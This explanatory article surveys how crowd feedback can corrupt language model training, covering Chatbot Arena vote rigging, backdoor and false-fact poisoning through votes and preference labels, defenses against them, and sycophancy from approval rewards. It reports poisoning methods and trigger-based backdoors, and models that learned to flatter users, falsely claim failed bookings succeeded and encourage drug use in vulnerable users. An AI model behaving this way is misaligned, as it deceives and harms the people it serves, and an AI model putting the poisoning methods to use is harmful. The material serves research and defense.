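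The researchers also tested a program to detect suspicious voters. It calculates how likely a user's votes would be if the user shared most people's preferences, and flags users whose votes are very unlikely. The program catches an attacker who always supports one model and votes at random on the others, but not one who follows the public ranking when the favored model is absent. The site could publish a slightly inaccurate ranking so that anyone who copied it would stand out, but this would also mislead honest readers. The researchers acknowledge that no such method can stop an attacker who hires enough real people. At the time, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings.

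*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. A model's rank depends on how its rivals do against one another, so an attacker can help it by voting in contests where it does not appear. In simulations, a few hundred such votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes, the model rose about ten places, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the contests in which it appeared.

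They also tested three defenses:

- Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, in which the attacker abstained whenever the favored model was absent. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- Looking for unusual voting patterns caught one version of the new attack. When the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, detection fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
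- Discarding votes that contradicted a strong expectation does not depend on accounts, so it still works when an attacker has many. With the strictest setting, the favored model still rose by six or seven places.

The last defense is also unfair to honest voters. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, the strictest setting discards every vote for the weaker model, including those from the quarter of voters who really preferred it. The stronger model then appears to win every time.

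An organized group can distort training data in a similar way. The methods in SafetyMix assume that a model trained on everyone's labels is right more often than the trolls are. If a group supplies most of the labels on an obscure subject, the model will learn the group's view, and honest users will seem unreliable.

### Honest people who disagree

SafetyMix had correct answers, but many ratings are matters of taste. In the earlier example, 58% of users wanted detailed answers and 42% wanted short ones. A model that predicted the majority's choice would disagree with the other 42% every time, and a trust score based on its predictions would rate them much like trolls. Removing them would leave only the users who wanted detailed answers.

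It is hard to measure how much this matters in practice, but the choice of whom to exclude can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of two preference datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers do not express real opinions, so removing them may improve the data. But people can also be inconsistent for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), for example, considers how a person's ratings may change with the conditions in which they work.

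Some developers have chosen to keep people who disagree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who in 2022 banned only a few crowdworkers, for very poor work, and did not filter the rest by how often they agreed. They hoped more varied data would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set.

Newer methods are designed to measure reliability without treating every disagreement as an error. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is from their choices between pairs of answers and filters the data accordingly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, and gives more reliable annotators more weight in training. This improved the trained models, but the method needs several people to judge the same answers, which rarely happens in ordinary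 chats. It also works best when the developer knows who gave each rating. One of the two datasets had no annotator IDs, so the researchers used the order of the ratings instead, which may have made the estimates less accurate.

A developer can also learn from someone who is reliably wrong. If a troll gets 80% of labels wrong, reversing all of them would make 80% right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) explores this option for feedback from several experts, alongside trusting or ignoring each one. Reversal depends on identifying the person correctly, because reversing a helpful user's labels would do more damage than discarding them. In SafetyMix, the researchers reversed individual suspect labels rather than all of a user's labels. With standard trolls, the error was 23%, compared with 19% when they removed the suspect labels.

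A single score for each person may be the wrong measure. Someone might rate recipes and code honestly but lie about one politician, and a good average would hide the lies. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) argues that no statistic calculated from the feedback alone can reveal this selective dishonesty. It proposes checking some feedback against known facts and learning which subjects each source is reliable on.

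Employers of paid annotators check for careless work by mixing in "golden questions," to which they already know the answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that error rates in preference data often exceed 20%, but also that preferences have no correct answers to check against. A chat service could still occasionally show users two answers, one with an obvious planted mistake, and see which they choose. This would identify many careless users without penalizing anyone for liking short answers. It would not catch an attacker who chose correctly on those tests and lied only about the subject they cared about. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that even one user's prompts and votes can change a model's behavior.

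## How much can a deliberate attacker change?

Trolls mostly lower the overall quality of the data. Someone who poisons data usually wants to make a particular change, such as getting an assistant to mention a brand, repeat a false news story or write code with a security hole, while keeping the model seemingly normal otherwise. How much an attacker can change depends on which part of the training data they control.

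### What the attacker controls

| What the attacker controls | Who might have this control | Why it can shift the model |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | A volunteer, a forum author or a hired contractor | Supervised fine-tuning makes the text of each example more likely |
| Preference labels | An annotator or the supplier of a dataset | Swapping the labels on a pair makes training favor the worse answer |
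| Only their own prompts and votes | Any user of a product | The prompt influences what the model writes, and the vote makes that answer more likely |

Many attacks plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a request contains a particular phrase or topic, called the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will probably never test for it.

Attackers have the most direct control when they can write the example answers a model is trained on. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. They changed 2% of the refusals (about 90 examples) by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and with almost none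 that didn't.

People who use a chat product can normally only rate the answers the model writes, and it is not obvious how ratings could teach a model a claim it would never make.

### Planting a false fact with votes

*LLM Hypnosis*, which Hilel, Andreas and colleagues published in July 2025 and revised in April 2026, shows how an attacker can use feedback to plant a falsehood in a model. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to state the falsehood some of the time, and gives a thumbs-up when it does. The answers have to vary, because a vote for an answer that the model was certain to give changes little. When the developer trains on these votes, the training alters the same parameters that the model uses to answer everyone, so some of the learned preference carries over to people who ask about the subject in an ordinary way.

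For their main test, the researchers invented an animal called a wag and tried to teach Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that wags live in the African jungle. They trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from the UltraFeedback dataset. They then counted how often the model gave a false statement about wags a higher probability than a sensible alternative.

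| Attacker's access | False answer chosen |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Prompts and votes | 51% |
| Prompts and votes, with prompts that also contained the test question | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

The model's score on a short version of MMLU stayed at around 60%, so a developer who watched only general benchmarks would have noticed nothing.

The same method worked on false financial news, such as a claim that US unemployment had jumped to 10.4%. Zephyr chose the false headline 80.7% of the time after the attack, though it already did so about a third of the time without any poisoning. The researchers also trained the model to write code that skips a check on a website's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. It chose the insecure version in 53% of comparisons, up from 3% or less.

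### Choosing a false answer and writing one

The test measured only which of two prepared answers the model gave the higher probability. A model can rank a falsehood first and still almost never write it, so these figures do not mean that 65% of people who asked about wags would have read about a jungle animal.

Hilel and colleagues added a test with open questions when they revised the paper, and the results were much weaker. With up to 5,000 training examples, of which up to 40% were poisoned, the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining and did not repeat the false facts. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false claims influenced 16% of its answers. The insecure code, by contrast, appeared in 60% of answers to open questions, even with 200 poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that votes can easily shift a model toward something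 it already knows how to do, but do not easily teach it something new.

The attack was also weaker with DPO. According to the paper's abstract, the effects persist under both methods, but the reported figures with DPO were only 11% for the two-answer test and 5% for open answers.

An October 2026 experiment by Wu, Hong and colleagues, reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, suggests why. The researchers used DPO to train two models on preference pairs, 10% of which they had poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI that nobody had asked for. The models assigned a higher probability to the poisoned answer than to its alternative in 6.5% and 1.3% of these pairs before training, and in 98.7% and 99.6% afterward. But only 30% and 7% of their answers to new prompts about AI expressed the negative view.

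DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of two answers, which it can do without making the preferred one more likely. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the poisoned answer and a one-in-a-million chance of writing the alternative. If training cuts the second chance to one in 10 billion and leaves the first alone, the model now favors the poisoned answer by ten to one but is no more likely to write it than before. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raises the probability of the example answer itself. When Wu and colleagues put their poison in example answers, the attack succeeded on 82% to 100% of new prompts across all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. They ran each combination only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference from DPO.

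### Some models resist and others do not

An attacker who supplies a preference dataset can write the answers as well as choose the labels. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on 22 open models. In one, they altered 3% of the pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration whenever the request contained a trigger.

The attack's success varied widely between models. On average, it raised the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In Qwen-2.5, the average increase was 31 points with 7 billion parameters, 78 with 14 billion and 54 with 32 billion, while in the Yi family the larger model resisted better. Results also differed by target. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack raised the share of answers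 mentioning Trump by 47 points, but the share mentioning immigration by less than 1 point. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like unpoisoned ones.

A second attack swapped the labels on 5% of pairs to make models worse in some respect when the trigger was present. It reduced helpfulness far more than honesty. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the helpfulness score fell by 58 points and the honesty score by 8.

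The variation makes it hard to predict how a commercial assistant would fare. A single attack is too little evidence to conclude that the tested model is safe if the attack fails, or that every model is vulnerable if it succeeds.

### Poisoning more than one stage

A later stage of training can mostly undo an attack on an earlier one. Sanderson and colleagues used clean data to preference-tune models that had acquired backdoors during supervised fine-tuning. The backdoors almost stopped working with both DPO and RLHF.

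However, the backdoor had not disappeared. It came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, using the same trigger. The table shows DPO results for their smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The first column gives the poisoned share of the refusal examples.

| Poisoned example answers | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
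| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The attack in the last row used only about 22 poisoned example answers. RLHF was harder to attack. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it revived a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning in the larger models (4 to 8 billion parameters). Even the combined attack failed on the smallest model.

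A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore find each one safe even though the whole process is not. This risk applies to user-generated data because one person's corrections and votes can go into different stages.

The danger comes mainly from coordination. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, the attacks did not reinforce each other, and the later one had more influence. A clean DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF also suppressed the first backdoor enough that a poisoned reward model could not restore it.

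### The number of poisoned examples, or their share?

In the earlier example of a service that collects 100,000 ratings a day, 200 poisoned votes would be 0.2% of one day's total. That would be too few to matter if an attack's success depends on the share of data that is poisoned, but it might be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned votes.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250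 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed to make Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. But they did not test preference feedback or check whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior.

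PoisonBench appears to support the opposite view, because it relates success to the poisoned share. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, Fu and colleagues fitted the formula

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoned share of the pairs. At a share of 3%, the formula gives mentions in about 4.5% of answers, compared with 0.06% without poison. At a share of 0.1%, it gives only 0.07%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but their own formula predicts very little effect at low shares. It also cannot settle the dispute. The dataset always had the same size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose and fell with the share.

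Hilel and colleagues varied the two separately in their test with false financial news. In both rows, the attacker supplied 1,000 votes.

| Ordinary votes | Poisoned share | False answer chosen without the attack | With the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 27% | 85% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 9% | 32% | 73% | 41 points |

The revised text appears to give the 73% figure for only 100 poisoned votes, but the first version gives it for 1,000. If the effect were proportional to the share of poisoned votes, the increase would have fallen from 58 points to about 16. It fell to 41, so their number clearly mattered more than their share, although dilution helped somewhat.

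The most likely explanation is that clean data protects a model only if it concerns the same thing as the poison. No clean document in the pretraining experiment showed the model what to do after the trigger. The ordinary votes in *LLM Hypnosis* were about unrelated subjects, and Zephyr had already trained on the dataset they came from, so they did little to counteract the poisoned votes. On a real service, 200 poisoned votes might make up 80% of the votes about an obscure company with 50 honest votes, but only 1% of those about a popular recipe with 20,000. If this is right, the relevant figure is the poisoned share of votes on the attacker's subject, and the least discussed subjects are the easiest to poison.

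These studies did not test whether the explanation holds for feedback. Hilel and colleagues used sets of at most 10,000 ordinary votes, a tenth of one day's ratings in the example. Their experiments do not show whether 1,000 poisoned votes would still work among millions, or whether honest votes on the same subject would cancel them.

### From the experiments to a real product

*LLM Hypnosis* shows that votes can plant a falsehood in a model, but it is weak evidence about how easily someone could do this to ChatGPT or Claude. The main results come from one small model that received a tenth of its feedback from the attacker. They were measured with a two-answer test, which overstates the effect users would see. The researchers also trained on every vote without checking any. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

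A commercial developer might also combine votes with other reward signals, as OpenAI has done, so a false answer that wins votes could still lose points for being incorrect. But a real attacker could spread the votes over many accounts and months, and the insecure code example shows that some attacks don't need a large share of the data, even when the model answers freely.

None of these studies reports an attack on a deployed assistant through feedback. The closest public case is Tay, and it is unclear whether its users changed the underlying model. A lack of reports would be only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack leaves general test scores almost unchanged and outsiders cannot inspect the votes that companies collect. Hilel and colleagues say they contacted major providers about the weakness.

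### Limiting what one person can do

The simplest defense is a cap on how many votes from one user go into training. InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user would have let through all 200 poisoned examples in the wag experiment. With a limit of 10, the attacker would need 20 accounts to submit those examples, or 100 accounts to supply 1,000 votes. At the $10 an account assumed earlier, 100 accounts would cost $1,000, so the cap would stop a bored individual but not a company or a government. A cap on votes about any one subject would hinder an attacker more, and few honest users would reach it. Trust scores would add little against someone who lies about only one subject.

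A developer can also discard votes on answers that the user dictated. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the false statements appeared in the attacker's prompts before the model wrote them. A program could ignore votes on answers that overlap heavily with the prompt. This would probably block the published attack, but it would also discard honest votes on translation, proofreading and editing. The shortened letter to a landlord, for instance, consists almost entirely of the tenant's own words. A better rule might discard the vote only when the prompt tells the model what to claim, but a model would have to judge when that happens, and attackers could try to disguise the instruction.

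Filters that look for strange text are less promising. Wu and colleagues tried two standard filters on their poisoned example answers, allowing each to flag up to 5% of clean examples by mistake. A filter for unnatural wording caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two, because the poisoned requests read more naturally than many clean ones. A filter for examples that were hard for the model to learn did no better, because the model had learned the poison especially well. The researchers note that looking for unusually easy examples might work, but an attacker who knew about the filter could make the poison harder to learn.

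### Testing the model after training

A held-out audit tests each new model on questions that the public has not seen. General benchmarks are no use for this, since MMLU scores stayed steady despite the attack. The audit has to ask open questions about particular subjects and compare the new model's answers with the old one's. It cannot cover every fact, but a developer could choose subjects that had recently attracted unusually many votes. This should work better against vote-only attacks like the one about wags than against backdoors, because a claim planted by votes alone is meant to appear in answers to ordinary questions.

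To find a backdoor, the audit also has to include the trigger or, sometimes, just something close to it. Fu and colleagues poisoned models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the models were also unhelpful when it gave 2026 or 2027. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, models usually behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

Developers who use RLHF have reason to inspect the reward model as well. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models trained to prefer harmful advice in narrow areas, such as home repair or personal finance, also came to prefer harmful answers to general questions. This happened far less in language models trained on the same data.

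In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a method for examining a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They found 32 features related to safety and used them to estimate how much each preference pair contributed to what the reward model learned about safety.

To show how much a few labels can matter, they then reversed the labels on some of the most instructive pairs and trained new reward models. The scores below are for the 1-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two.

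| Labels reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5%, chosen for their effect on safety | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen for their effect on safety | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Random labeling errors, like those careless users make, hardly affected safety. But reversing about 500 well-chosen labels out of 102,000 did real damage that did not show up in the chat score.

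The same tool can clean data. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked worst for safety raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. However, Shi, Xie and colleagues tested this on ordinary errors, not planted ones. They also built the tool from a reward model trained on the original, unattacked data, whereas a developer whose data already contained poison would be using a tool built from a model trained on that poison.

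### Changing how the model learns

Some training methods try to tolerate bad labels instead of finding them. In PoisonBench, a variant of DPO that allows for random errors hardly helped, with an average attack success of 28.6 compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. IPO, a method less prone to overfitting, did somewhat better at 22.7. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead removes suspect pairs or gives them less weight, and sets a mathematical limit on how far a given number of reversed labels can distort training. The guarantee depends on the developer's guess at that number, and removing suspect pairs also introduces some distortion.

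The order of training may matter more. Clean preference tuning suppressed the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues had planted in example answers, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened theirs. A developer could therefore train on user-generated data in the earlier stages and save the most trustworthy data for last. An attacker who can reach only the early stages would then be much less likely to succeed, though this would not guarantee safety, because a backdoor can survive in a form that later poisoned data reactivates.

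The most thorough defense is to use rewards that don't depend on votes. Sanderson and colleagues argue, without testing it, that training is essentially immune to poisoned preferences when a fixed rule scores the answers, such as by comparing a mathematics answer with a known solution. This defense doesn't help with questions of taste, and it protects only what the rule checks. The insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis* worked as well as the secure version, so a test of only whether the code worked would have given both full marks.

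## What happens when a model is trained to win users' approval?

Most people who rate an assistant do so in good faith, giving a thumbs-up to answers they like. But they may like an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025 to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this as a possible safety problem, especially since people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

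On May 2, OpenAI published an early assessment of the causes. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI did not report how the model would have behaved without the new reward, so the case does not show how much users' ratings contributed.

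Before the release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions and released the update.

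The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. It measured success partly by thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so a flattering model could pass as easily as a helpful one.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

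OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It planned to let some users volunteer to try new models early, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

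### How a small change in weight can tip the balance

Suppose a tenant has written a furious letter to their landlord and asks an assistant whether it is ready to send. The assistant could answer candidly that the threats in the second paragraph weaken a good case, or it could flatter the tenant by calling the letter powerful and correcting two commas. The scores below are invented.

| | Primary reward | Approval |
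|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the total reward is the primary reward plus w times approval, the candid answer scores 0.8 + 0.4w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The totals are equal when w is 0.4, and training favors the flattering answer when w is higher.

The flattering answer can also come out ahead when nobody changes the weight on approval. With w at 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.92 and the flattering one 0.87. If other changes then halve the weight on the primary reward, the flattering answer leads by 0.57 to 0.52. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that several changes together weakened the primary reward.

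Training turns small leads into large differences in behavior, as in the earlier example of long and short answers. If the model again starts out giving each answer half the time and the drift penalty β is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 makes it give the favored answer 73% of the time. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 would increase how often it gives the flattering answer from 27% to 73%.

### When training amplifies agreement

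A model can agree with a user's mistake in many different ways, and some will score higher than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes such agreement more common. Let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with the mistake before training. In the ideal case, where training fully maximizes the RLHF objective, the share changes by

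p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the model almost never makes the mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training has little to amplify.

Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 0.9. Agreeing answers then average only 0.45. With β at 0.1, m₁ is about 859 and m₀ about 148, so a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 85% of the time afterward. With β at 1, which keeps the model much closer to its starting point, it would agree 49% of the time. A developer who compared only average scores would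 miss the danger that training harder, with a lower β, could make the model agree more often.

The bias in the reward comes from people who choose an answer that agrees with them over one that corrects them. Collecting ratings from people on both sides of an issue does not solve this. If supporters and opponents of a policy each reward answers that agree with them, a reward model can learn to reward agreement whatever the user believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

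Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because they find it supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, ratings from the person who asked the question should produce a more sycophantic model than ratings from someone else. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but it would be a problem for chat products, where the person who rates an answer is nearly always the person who asked.

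Researchers tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

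### Training on nothing but approval

While OpenAI combined approval with other rewards, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns when approval is the only reward, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they used KTO to make the best-rated behavior more likely and the worst-rated less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

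| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the dangers so that the user would go ahead |
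| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all these situations, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, it told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that using the drug before a critic's visit was a great idea. The incentive was less direct in the advice setting, where simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model therefore learned to steer users toward that step.

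In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they made most users give sensible ratings and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. They also gave the model notes about each user, similar to an assistant's memory. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group while behaving properly with everyone else. In one example, two nearly identical users had shouted at colleagues and family. The model advised the one who seemed independent from his notes to look for the causes of his anger, but told the one who seemed gullible that his staff and family were to blame.

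In further tests, half the users were vulnerable. The model could sometimes tell them from the other users by subtle differences in their first messages, or by their replies, though less reliably.

### Attempts to repair it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer could have concluded the problem was under control.

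They then had GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The judge often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When the tool failed for someone who wanted a film festival pass, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. This was much harder for the judge to recognize as harmful than a lie.

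In the therapy and politics settings, the model learned to cause harm even though the judge was good at detecting it. The conversations left after filtering were borderline, but training on them still made the model more harmful.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the damage. The trained models often scored about the same as before, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. The most reliable way to find such behavior is to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

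### What simulated users can show

The experiment shows what training can do when ratings follow a certain pattern, but not how many real people rate this way, because the researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful answers. They argue that it is plausible that at least a small minority of real users would do the same, which is all the 2% result requires. They did not test real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining a model would have been costly and letting it encourage drug use would have been unethical.

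The setup also differs from a commercial one. The model was small, its users' approval was the only reward, and the notes in the 2% experiment made vulnerable users easy to identify. A larger model might be better at recognizing harm, but also at working out which users it can persuade. The experiment is good evidence that the risk exists, but it does not show how likely a product is to develop the problem.

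### How real people rate agreement

In experiments, people clearly preferred agreement to criticism. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments about personal conflicts, with 2,405 American participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticized that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

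Participants rated the supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments with imagined and real conflicts where the researchers reported percentages for trust, these replies raised it by 6% to 9% and made people 13% more willing to return for similar advice. But in the live chats, supportive replies also made people 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they did not know they were rewarding flattery.

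The experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues tried to write one, but people often took it as support. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps fill this gap by including a model's ordinary behavior. The study used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one left as it was and three instructed to be candid, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one version.

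People rated the candid version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small difference. Nor can it separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. The researchers had told the candid version to be respectful, but people still rated it lower for respect. A warmer way of disagreeing might have earned better ratings.

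### Thumbs ratings from a real product

Anthropic's data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is less controlled but more realistic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their values. Examples from the wider study include Claude confirming users' stories of persecution and writing complete messages for them to send to a partner.

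Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when users had acted on the advice or adopted the judgment and the conversation contained signs of actual harm, often including regret. It stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Users can mark down an answer once they see that it hurt them, but they have no reason to do so if they still believe the false story.

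These results are correlations. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The classifier also covered more than flattery. Still, a developer who rewarded every thumbs-up would have rewarded these conversations slightly more than ordinary ones.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in language models in 2022, and it has persisted through several generations of models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. By their measure, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time on average.

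Naveed and Fain's measurements of GPT-5.4-mini are more recent. In the pressure test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In the two-sided test, the model received a description of the same quarrel from each person's point of view, and the table shows how often it told both people they were not at fault.

| | Candid | Ordinary | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
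| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Sided with both people | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct answers without pressure (MMLU-Pro) | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

The ordinary model often gave in to users, although it knew as much as the candid one. It also praised work more when the user claimed to like it, in 94.7% of comparisons that were not ties. The candid instructions lowered this to 65.2%. An instruction can therefore remove much of a model's sycophancy with almost no loss of knowledge, but the candid model still sided with both people in about a fifth of quarrels. Larger models may behave differently.

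### Giving approval less weight

In the example of the furious letter, any weight on approval below 0.4 keeps the candid answer ahead, but the limit depends on the question. If the primary reward scored the candid answer only 0.05 higher instead of 0.2, the limit would fall to 0.1. For personal advice, a general reward may barely distinguish a good answer from a pleasant one, so almost any weight on approval could put the pleasant answer ahead. A single low weight would therefore make sycophancy less common but wouldn't rule it out.

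Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward only when an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

β log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. In the earlier example with one charming answer in ten, it comes to about 0.18. This would keep agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 85%, but it would not reduce it any further. The developer also needs a program that can recognize agreement and must know that the user is wrong. This is feasible for a date or a calculation, but much harder for one side of a quarrel. The researchers did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

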